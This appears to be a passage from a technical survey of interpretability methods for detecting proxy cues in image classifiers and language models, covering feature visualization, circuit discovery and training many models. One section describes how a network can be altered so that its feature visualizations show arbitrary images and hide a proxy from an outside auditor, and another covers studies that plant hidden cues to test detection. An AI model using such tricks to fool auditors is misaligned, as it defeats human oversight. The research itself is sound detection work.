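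The weight λ sets the trade-off between activation and variety. Suppose that in a batch of two, the best picture has an activation of 10, and the best picture showing a different cue has an activation of 7 and a similarity of 0.2 to the first. Because the double sum counts each pair twice, two copies of the best picture score 20 − 2λ and the two different pictures score 17 − 0.4λ, so the second cue appears only if λ is above about 1.9. Pairing the best picture with an irrelevant one that the unit hardly responds to, with an activation of 2 and a similarity of 0, scores 12, so the irrelevant picture replaces the second cue once λ is above 12.5.

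In a real network, nobody knows these numbers beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that it is unclear how different the pictures should be, or which measure of difference to use.

Generating varied inputs can correct a wrong guess about a unit. Olah and colleagues first generated a single picture for one unit in the image classifier GoogLeNet, and it showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. In a varied batch, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. Real images that excited the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour to dog fur.

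Olah and colleagues warn that penalizing similarity can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and make pictures differ in unnatural ways. To check for this, a tester can record each picture's activation without the penalty, or set the penalty's weight λ to zero and continue the ascent. If a picture stays the same, it is at a separate activation peak. If it turns back into the first picture, the difference may have come from the penalty or from a real cue too weak to persist without it. The tester can then add the suspected cue to an ordinary photograph and see whether the activation rises.

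### One concept, several cues, or a unit with several jobs

A varied set of pictures has at least three possible explanations. The pictures may show one concept in several forms, as red, green and yellow peppers probably do. They may show separate cues for one class, as fish and reels seem to. Or they may come from a hidden unit that responds to unrelated concepts, like another of Olah and colleagues' units, which responded to cats, foxes and car bodies.

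It isn't always obvious whether a unit detects one general feature or several separate ones. Nguyen and colleagues found a hidden unit whose picture seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so it might detect "something underwater" or respond to several separate things. They tried two attribution methods, including LRP, but neither settled the question.

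Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, test whether a channel responds to the same concept in two classes of image. If it does, the same channels in the previous layer should drive it for both classes. They multiply each earlier channel's activation by its gradient, average over the images of each class, and compare the two lists by cosine similarity. They treat the concepts as distinct if the similarity is below 0.5. The similarity was 0.47 for a ResNet-50 channel that mattered to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower".

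They then split such channels in two by cutting the connections that served one concept or the other. On images of each concept, the matching half's activation was 114% or 125% of the original channel's, and the other half's was slightly negative. So the two responses had largely separate inputs. But the threshold is still somewhat arbitrary, and a single concept could also have several routes into a channel, such as one for the front of a car and one for the side.

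The comparison also covers only what excites a channel, but a proxy matters because of its effect on the output. To find out whether fish and reels are separate cues, a tester would add a fish to pictures with no reel, add a reel to pictures with no fish, and record the "fishing reel" score. If each raises the score on its own, the model has two cues, and conflict inputs can show which is stronger. For the peppers, the tester would change only the colour. For the unit that responds to cats and cars, the tester would measure whether a cat raises any car score, since other units may cancel the effect.

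*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) automates part of this work with a method that constructs inputs from a hypothesised concept and checks whether the neuron responds as predicted.

### Do the pictures reflect ordinary behaviour?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone can alter a model so that its feature visualizations, the images made by optimizing an input to activate a unit, show almost anything. They added a small circuit to the image classifier Inception-V1 that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during optimization with 99.49% accuracy. On photographs, a unit behaves normally. During optimization, the circuit connects it to something else, such as a filter containing the Mona Lisa. They used the same method to shuffle the visualizations for the whole last layer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to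 68.7%. A developer could use this to hide a proxy from an outside auditor.

For a tester who trained the model, Geirhos and colleagues' results on unmodified networks matter more than their results on modified ones. They compared the activations for an optimised picture of a class with those for photographs of the same class, layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was about 0 through the first two thirds of Inception-V1 and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for an optimised picture of a crocodile were no more like those for crocodile photographs than those for photographs of flowers or pizza.

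An optimised picture may therefore reach a high score in a way that photographs seldom do, and the score may be far above its normal range. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports a unit in an image generator whose activation is normally between 3 and 5. The optimised picture raised it to 14.3 and mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, maximised a model's prediction of activity in a face-selective area of the brain. The predicted activity for the resulting images was about four times as high as for a photograph of a face.

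A clear picture of a unit also doesn't mean that the network uses it. In ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels that were never active on any ImageNet training image. The pictures generated for these channels looked as ordinary as those for active channels.

Finally, Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing where a function has its highest and lowest values helps very little in predicting its other values. Without strong assumptions about the function, no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between the two. With the cues from the model above, the functions "the larger of 4·c1 and 3·c2" and "4·c1" both have a maximum of 4 at c1 = 1 and a minimum of 0 when both cues are absent. The same two pictures therefore correctly show the extremes of a model that uses two cues and a model that uses one. Varied pictures can reveal a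 lower peak, here the 3 at c2 = 1, but only if the search reaches it.

### How often people find a planted cue

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how useful such pictures are. They trained 12 false associations into a ResNet-50. Four depended on a small patch, such as a smiley emoji, four on an ordinary object, and four on the style of the whole image. For example, they trained the network to label any photograph containing a fork as "cicada".

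In one study, researchers used nine methods to generate pictures for each planted cue, showed participants ten pictures at a time, and asked them to choose the cue from eight options. Each method had 100 participants, and another 100 saw pictures from all nine. No method averaged 50% correct, where guessing would give 12.5%, and none worked in general for the style cues. Combining the methods gave the highest score, but not by a statistically significant margin. Visualising the ten inner neurons that most increased the target class's score worked less well than visualising the score itself, probably because several neurons together recognise a cue and many of them also respond to other things.

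Natural proxies are probably harder to find than planted ones, because planted cues tend to be strong and a real tester has no list of eight options. But attribution did poorly even with more help. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the planted patch, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating it.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that later methods beat the earlier best of 49% on the same test. Entrants also tried to identify four secret cues by any method, and two of the five entries found all four. Both compared the network with a copy that lacked the planted cues. One looked for concepts that affected the network with the cues but not the clean copy. When a network learns a proxy in ordinary training, there is no clean copy to compare it with, so this success may not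 carry over.

Tagade and Rumbelow's entry is closer to the problem of finding a second cue. They optimised varied pictures of each class and found three of the four secret cues. Maximising the raw score had tended to bring out the class's strong natural features and obscure the planted cue. This tendency remained after they changed the objective, and they concluded that reliable results would probably need larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity weight. Two other entries penalised pictures for resembling the target class, which is a more direct way to keep a known cue from obscuring the others.

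### Image generators

A tester can also restrict the search to realistic pictures by optimising the input to an image generator. If G turns a code h into an image, gradient ascent changes h to raise a(G(h)). The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes an early version whose pictures looked much more natural but had limited diversity. One way to vary the pictures was to activate two units together. For example, activating "bird" with "apron" gives a different bird from activating "bird" with "candles".

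In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) search over words instead, adjusting a text prompt until a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, produces pictures that activate the classifier. They applied this method to the five most active features for "dog sled" in an image classifier. None of the five included a sled, which agrees with an existing dataset that labels them all as spurious.

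They also generated 100 images per class for 30 classes, 15 with spurious features and 15 with features of the object itself. For the object classes, the optimised prompt scored 88 out of 100 and the bare class name scored 86. For the spurious classes, the optimised prompt scored 63 and the class name 43. This is consistent with optimisation finding context that the class name leaves out, but the groups were small and scores varied widely between classes.

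DEXTER's best result involves the link between hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs, the kind of cue on which SpRAy failed. An ordinary classifier had only 47.7% accuracy on its worst group. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words DEXTER found to pick out the affected images and retrained, which raised worst-group accuracy to 91.3%. GEORGE, which clusters activations, reached 54.9%. However, DEXTER's approach relies on words, and many visual cues are harder to describe than gender.

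This limitation shows in tests by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. For one wing-like feature of the vision model DINOv3, DEXTER's pictures reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues avoid words by having the feature's activation guide the diffusion model directly. They aim to draw samples from:

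q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is how likely the generator is to produce image x without guidance, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β is the strength of the guidance. Sampling should suit a search for several cues, because cues that activate the feature less strongly still appear in some of the images. If two kinds of image are equally common and have activations of 4 and 3, then at β = 1 about 27% of these samples show the weaker cue. At β = 5, fewer than 1% do, so strong guidance brings back the problem of missing weaker cues.

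All four human raters found the shared concept clearer in Zhou and colleagues' pictures than in those of two earlier methods. Zhou and colleagues also compared ordinary neurons with sparse features, which a second network extracts by rebuilding the activations from a few active parts at a time. The language model GPT-5.4 rated 74% of the sparse features and 28% of the neurons as interpretable. But the raters had to name what four pictures had in common, so a unit that responds to two real cues could get a low rating even if every picture was accurate.

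Generators also bias the images towards the kind they were trained on. When Zhou and colleagues switched to a diffusion model trained only on faces, picture quality dropped noticeably. A generator trained on clean photographs would probably never produce the stretched borders that SpRAy found on aeroplane pictures. Less realistic pictures may be more informative about artefacts like these.

### Counterfactual images and text

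A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to a particular image that would make the model give another chosen answer. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes this as an intervention on the input, like activation maximization but with a different goal. For a photograph of a husky, the smallest change that produces "wolf" might be adding snow. Because the rest of the photograph stays the same, the result is easier to interpret than a picture made from noise. But the search returns only one change, so to find a second cue, a tester would have to forbid changes to the background and search again.

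Text is harder to optimise because it consists of separate words or word pieces, which can't be changed in small steps. DEXTER gets around this by using a smooth approximation to choosing a word, and a similar method could search for prompts that activate a unit in a language model.

Searching existing text is simpler than generating new inputs. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines the 50 samples that activate each neuron most strongly. One neuron responded mainly to "There are" and "The table" in two texts, and to "laptop", "monitor" and "mouse" in another. Another neuron responded to both donuts and carrots. These examples don't show whether each neuron responds to the words themselves or to something else in the sentence. A tester could check this by replacing one word at a time.

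## Separating mechanisms inside a language model

A language model's answer depends on many components, so knowing what activates one neuron reveals little about how the model reached it. Researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the rest are ablated. If a model has two strategies for a task, each should have its own circuit. But the usual method returns one circuit per task no matter how many strategies the model has, and repeated runs can return different circuits even when the model has only one strategy.

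### How researchers find a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Their main components are attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. The final total gives each possible next token a raw score, called its logit. An *edge* is a path from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have about a million.

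Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect prompts for a task and pair each with a corrupted version that lacks the clue to the answer. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary", and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a random name.
2. For each prompt, score every edge by how much the output changes when that edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Testing a million edges one by one is too slow, so most methods estimate the change from gradients.
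3. Average each edge's score over all the prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the highest averages, such as the top 5%, and ablate the others.
5. Measure the circuit's *faithfulness* on new prompts.

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit recovers:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If m is 5 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit and −1 for the fully ablated model, faithfulness is 4.8/6, or 0.8, a common minimum threshold. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because the parts outside the circuit may lower m in the full model. It is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

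The choice of corrupted prompt can hide a cue. An edge gets a score only if its value differs between the original and corrupted prompts, so a corruption that changes c1 but not c2 gives no score to an edge that carries only c2. A tester looking for several proxies should therefore repeat the search with corruptions that change different cues.

### Averaging merges mechanisms

Suppose half the prompts depend on edge A and the other half on edge B, and each edge scores 1 on the prompts that depend on it and 0 on the rest. Both edges average 0.5, so both are probably kept, and the resulting circuit works on every prompt and looks like one mechanism. If only 2% of prompts depend on B, its average is 0.02 and it may be left out. Overall faithfulness would barely fall, because the circuit still works on the other 98%.

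Rai, Geva and Yao tested this by mixing two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B handles in different ways. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, and has to name what box D contains. Each of the three circuits in the table contains 5% of the model's edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
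|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the arithmetic circuit nor the entity-binding circuit works on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appear only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

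This pattern held in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with the main scoring method. With a cruder gradient estimate, it held in seven of nine. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so the procedure had in effect dropped one mechanism instead of merging the two.

### Several mechanisms within one task

Addition and boxes are plainly separate tasks, so it matters more whether a single task can involve several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of name but keeping the rule. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, testing each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

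Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

Results are hard to interpret when a circuit transfers in only one direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, given a list of eight boxes, the circuit for questions about the first box scores only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scores 0.93. But the eighth box's circuit scores higher on questions about the first box than the first box's own circuit does. One mechanism might include the other, or they might be separate mechanisms that share some parts.

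The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms. In GPT-2, for example, the circuit for sentences about Mary and John scored 0.56 on sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y", while those sentences' own circuit scored 0.83. On the Mary and John sentences, the "Person X" and "Person Y" circuit scored 0.60, while their own circuit scored 0.73.

These proportions mostly describe one task, entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. The threshold for failure allows for chance in the choice of test prompts but not for differences between repeated searches for the same circuit. In three of the seven pairs, the weaker of the two failures passed the threshold by two percentage points or less, so a second search might have changed the result. The GPT-2 example passed it by almost nine points.

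### Clustering prompts before finding circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao's remedy, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, groups the prompts before averaging. Their version resembles SpRAy, with attributions on edges instead of pixels:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution, and record only which edges are in it.
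3. Compress each record to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the records vary most.
4. Divide the prompts into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

In all three models, on mixtures of tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, the clusters' circuits worked on their own task and scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other. Circuits from random splits of the same sizes worked on both tasks. This was an easy test, though, because anyone could tell addition problems from sentences about boxes by reading them.

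Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 87% to 100% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The circuits divided the variants clearly in four of these pairs and partly in a fifth, but random splits also produced a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random splits.

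Rai, Geva and Yao also set the number of groups for the algorithm in these within-task tests. When the algorithm chose the number, it typically made 10 groups for sets with only two or three variants. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not know the right number.

A clean cluster also may not indicate a separate mechanism. One task was to continue a repeating list of names, with variants that differed in how far back the model had to look to find its place. In Llama-3.1-8B, 199 of the simplest variant's 200 prompts formed a cluster of their own. Yet the circuits for all the variants transferred in both directions. The model may have used different edges for the simplest variant, but the transfer test provides no evidence of a different mechanism.

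### Sound and faulty mechanisms for closing parentheses

Mechanisms can also compete on the same prompt, and then sorting the prompts cannot separate them. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Failure by Interference*. They gave seven language models a simple coding task, in which each model saw a line of code with one to four open parentheses and had to produce the token that closed them all. Every model was perfect with one or two parentheses, but most did badly with three or four. The GPT-2 models never got four right.

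The researchers measured each component's contribution by converting its output directly into logits, a technique called the logit lens. A component counted as correct on a prompt if it gave the right closing token at least as high a logit as each of the three wrong ones. They called its mechanism sound if it was correct on at least 70% of prompts for two or more different numbers of parentheses.

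Most components that passed 70% did so for only one number. Of CodeLlama-7B's 1,024 attention heads, 27 passed for one number, six for two, and one for all four. The last head was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96%, so the rest of the model sometimes overrode that head's correct output.

One feed-forward neuron in CodeLlama helps explain the errors. It adds a fixed pattern to the output, scaled by a multiplier. A positive multiplier raises the logits for the three- and four-parenthesis tokens and lowers the logit for the one-parenthesis token, and a negative multiplier does the reverse. The multiplier averages −1.04 when the code needs one parenthesis and 1.29 when it needs four, so the neuron helps in both cases. But whenever it raises the logit for four, it also raises the logit for three. Many components have this problem, and the model has to rely on their combined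 effect.

Suppose a reliable head adds 2 to the logit for four parentheses, while ten unreliable components each add 0.3 to the logit for three. The wrong answer gets a total of 3 and the right answer gets 2, so the model answers wrongly. Multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.6 raises the right answer's total to 3.2, which is enough to correct the model. Similarly, Rai, Moran and colleagues ranked components by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. In some models, this raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% without harming general coding ability. This is good evidence that the models already contained a mechanism capable of producing the right answer.

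However, the sound mechanisms may not track the target. All the test prompts came from one template, which added parentheses by nesting calls to a function named "str". The number of parentheses was always one more than the number of times "str" appeared in the nested code, so a head that counted "str" would look sound on these prompts but fail on code with other function names. The attention patterns don't settle this, because the best head attended mainly to the name of the first function that was still open. Replacing some of the function names, or closing some of the calls early, would show whether a head tracks the target or counts "str".

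Rai, Geva and Yao point to similar findings in other tasks. For instance, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) conclude from such cases that a model can reach a right answer without using a sound mechanism, and may still have one when it answers wrongly.

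### Recalled facts against copied text

A language model can complete a sentence with a fact it learned in training or with a word it copies from the prompt. In most text these strategies give the same answer, so telling them apart requires a conflict input. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) used prompts containing a false statement. For example, a prompt redefines the official language of Australia as Indonesian and then asks what the official language is. The answer "Indonesian" indicates copying, and "English" suggests recall.

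Ortu and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B whose output favoured the true answer, and concluded that these heads work by suppressing the false word. When the researchers increased the heads' attention to that word, the models gave the true answer about half the time.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025). GPT-2 normally gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying two heads' attention to the false word by 10 raised the count to 5,274. Multiplying it by 100 lowered the count to 70, because the model began to produce other words. Moderate changes to randomly chosen heads in the same layers mostly left the false answer in place, so the effect depended on these particular heads.

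They then replaced the false word in the prompt with the true one. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. Strengthening the heads should not have lowered accuracy if they suppress only falsehoods, so they evidently suppress copying in general, which helps only when the copied word is wrong.

Some of the apparent recall may also have been copying. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the right answer, as "Bank of Canada" would if the answer were "Canada". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the true word nor the false one. GPT-2's apparent competition between recalling and copying was therefore partly a competition between copying from two different places in the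 prompt. In Pythia-6.9B the gap was much smaller, and strengthening the heads raised true answers from about 30% to about 40% on prompts whose subject didn't contain the answer. Recall therefore seems to play a larger part in the bigger model.

The balance between the strategies also depended on wording. Changing the first sentence from a plain statement to one beginning "Consider" raised GPT-2's true answers from 412 to 2,186. Averaging also hid some of the heads involved. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the copied word when the answer was a place and the recalled word when it was a language. Its average effect across the dataset was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages would probably have missed it.

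### Different circuits for the same mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that different circuits often aren't a sign of different mechanisms. In the main task, the model saw five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and had to copy the target as the next word. The researchers made separate sets of prompts from rarer and more common words. The rule was always the same, so any difference between circuits could only come from the words or from the search for circuits.

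One study found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Its search method removes edges one at a time, as long as each removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. The study ran the search three times for each model and set of prompts, sampling new words each time.

Most of the circuits' apparent specialisation came from the search used to find them. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, this overlap averaged 0.37 for circuits from different word frequencies and 0.39 for repeated searches at the same frequency. The gap was small but statistically reliable in every model.

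To test whether the differences between the sets mattered, they took the edges common to all the sets and added those unique to one word frequency. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that frequency and by 0.733 on the others. If the added edges were specific to rare words, for example, they should have helped much less with common ones. Across the five models, the gain on other frequencies was 81% to 97% of the gain on the frequency the edges came from. Edges found in at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuit in every model except the smallest.

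They also swapped the model's internal state at the final position between prompts from different frequencies. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, and the frequency made almost no difference. This test doesn't rely on the circuits, so it is independent evidence that the computation was the same.

To check that the test could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew the answer. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Six of the ten models learned both rules and passed a check for separate parts. In these six, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not table lookup, and disabling feed-forward blocks did the reverse. Their circuit overlap was 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for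 different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Their work also exposes a common flaw in how circuits are measured. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including connections the search rejected. In the largest model, the connections common to all the sets had an accuracy of 0.12 when tested alone and about 0.97 when the extra connections were kept. This flaw could easily make two incomplete circuits look interchangeable.

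Other research also suggests that circuits aren't unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues (2025) checked every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions and found several that made no errors. Chen and colleagues (2026), as described by Rai, Geva and Yao, found that several circuits that share few edges can each support the same task in language models.

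Rai, Geva and Yao's own data show that overlap between circuits reveals little by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap of only 0.36, lower than in six of the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. Yet each circuit was as faithful on the other's problems as the circuit made for those problems. Their case for separate mechanisms therefore depends on the failed transfers. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results don't contradict that case, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were, while Rai, Geva and Yao also changed the structure of the prompt.

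### From circuits to proxies

Circuits can pass a transfer test even when they rely on different proxies. In the two-cue model with weights (2, 2), one circuit could consist of the part that reads c1 and another of the part that reads c2. With the other part set to zero, each circuit gives a score of 2 and the right label on every training-like "wolf" input. The circuits share no edges and transfer perfectly, so a tester might conclude that they carry out one mechanism. But on a conflict input, one outputs "wolf" and the other "husky". Transfer tests meant to find proxies therefore need to include conflict inputs. This problem is unlikely in the copying task because its words are random, but ordinary language has many cues that agree with each other.

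Two mechanisms may also carry out the same rule, so finding two circuits doesn't show that a model has learned two proxies. GPT-2's circuits for names and for labels like "Person X" might both pick out whoever the sentence mentions only once. If so, having two circuits doesn't affect which answer the model prefers, but it could affect repair, since retraining on names might leave the circuit for labels unchanged.

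Finding a single circuit does not show that there is a single proxy. Franco and colleagues (2026), whose work Bayat Makou and colleagues discuss, found that the same attention head can carry different information for different prompts, which a list of edges would not reveal. A circuit, like a relevance map, can also miss a dormant proxy unless some of the prompts lack the main cue.

Circuits are most useful once a tester has specific proxies in mind. If one circuit seems to copy and another to recall, the tester can run each alone on prompts where copying and recall give different answers. Different answers from the two circuits would show that they implement different proxies, but not that either one explains the full model's answer, so the tester should measure faithfulness again on those prompts. A circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.9 where the proxies agreed may recover much less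 of the model's behaviour where they conflict.

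## Training many models to see which solutions the data allow

The methods so far examine one finished model, so they can find only the cues it learned. Training more models on the same data can reveal others. If one wolf classifier relies on snow and another on ear shape, both cues fit the data, and a tester has two candidates to look for in the model that will be deployed. The simplest way to get different models is to repeat ordinary training with different random seeds and settings. A tester can also train several solutions together and penalise them for giving related answers.

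### Retraining with different seeds

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They changed only the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence contains the same words as the first but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Earlier studies had found similar variation on artificial tasks, but this one showed it on natural language, and later comparisons followed its approach.

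Such a split can show up in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the 100 copies fall into separate basins of low error. Within a basin, moving from one copy's weights to another's does not raise the error much. Copies that used sentence structure lay in different basins from copies that relied on shared words. A tester might therefore be able to detect different strategies in a population before finding an input that separates them.

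The number of copies limits what a comparison can find. If 5% of runs learn a certain proxy, there is a 60% chance that none of ten copies will learn it, and an 8% chance that none of 50 will. If none of 50 copies has the proxy, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of runs with the same data and settings learn it.

A rule can also fit the data perfectly without any of the trained models learning it. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Every question in the training data fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. For "The dog does chase the cats that do sleep", both rules move "does". For "The dog that can't swim does bark", the first rule moves "can't" and the second moves "does", and only the second gives a correct question.

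The models also had to copy other statements unchanged, and these statements determined which rule they learned. When none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the main-verb rule. When every copied statement had such a clause, the models strongly favoured that rule. A tester who saw only the first 50 models might have concluded that the training questions allow just one rule.

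With a mixture of copied statements, the result depended on the seed. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on the unambiguous sentences every 2,000 training steps. Runs in which this accuracy settled ended at 100% or 0%, so each followed one rule. In other runs it kept swinging between high and low, although accuracy on sentences like those in training stayed perfect. When the copied statements had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, models could also settle by memorising those structures without learning either rule in general.

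### What 270 bracket classifiers learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compared both the behaviour and the insides of a large population. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets True or False. Two rules fit the training data:

- The counting rule gives True if the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
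- The nesting rule also requires that no point in the string has had more closing than opening brackets so far.

The counting rule requires o(n) = c(n) for a string of length n, where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets in the first j symbols. The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

Half the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `((()`. The conflict strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but didn't nest correctly, like `())(`. A model that counts brackets labels all of these True, and a model that checks nesting labels them all False.

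The models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also used three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights that do little to reduce error. For each combination of settings, they trained 15 models with different initial weights and data orders. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on training-like strings, but they differed widely on the conflict strings:

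| Layers | Models | Counting rule on every conflict string | First-symbol heuristic | Nesting rule on at least 90% | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

Li and colleagues plotted the models by their outputs on the conflict strings and found clusters for counting, nesting and the first-symbol heuristic. They take this as evidence that models either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. That describes the one-layer models well but the deeper ones less well, since most of the deeper ones are in the last column. Some of these came close to a rule (another 15 three-layer models scored below 10% for nesting), but many were inconsistent. Only three of the 270 models followed the nesting rule on every conflict string.

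The proportions also depend on the settings Li and colleagues chose. If they had trained only one-layer models, they would never have seen the nesting rule. They also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, and none learned the counting rule. Weight decay favoured counting in one- and three-layer models and nesting in two-layer models. The number of attention heads made no significant difference. With the same settings, changing either the initial weights or the data order could shift accuracy on the conflict strings by more than 90 percentage points.

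### A heuristic that appears only outside the training data

The 18 models in the fourth column labelled a conflict string True if it began with an opening bracket and False if it didn't. They can't have relied on this heuristic alone in training, because they got at least 99% of training strings right and the heuristic would get only about 75%. Every True training string begins with an opening bracket, but so do about half of the False ones.

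Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a "vestigial" circuit that was useful early in training and that the model later learned to suppress, but only on strings like those in its training data. All 18 models were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs. Many one-layer models that ended up counting also seem to have passed through a first-symbol phase. For a while, they scored about 55% on the conflict strings, as the heuristic would, and the copies saved during this phase almost always answered according to the first symbol. However, Li and colleagues saved only five copies of each model during training and did not isolate the circuit.

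Another possible explanation, which requires no suppression, is that the model answers True only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket. This rule gets every training string right, because all those with equal counts begin with an opening bracket. In the conflict strings the counts are always equal, so the first symbol alone decides the answer. To tell the explanations apart, a tester could take False training strings, swap the first symbol with a later one so that the counts stay the same, and see whether the score changes. If it does, the first symbol still affects the score on those strings, but the count outweighs it.

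Under either explanation, these models use at least two cues, and one of them, the first-symbol heuristic, is a dormant proxy because it has no visible effect on the training data. It arose without anyone planting it, unlike the insecure code that researchers trained a model to write. It appeared only in one-layer models without weight decay, so the result shows that ordinary training can create dormant proxies, but not how often this happens in larger models.

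### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on strings like those in the training data. The models answer at a marker after the last bracket, and each attention head spreads its attention from that marker over the string. The researchers looked for heads whose attention separated "violations", positions where closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones, from the other positions. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

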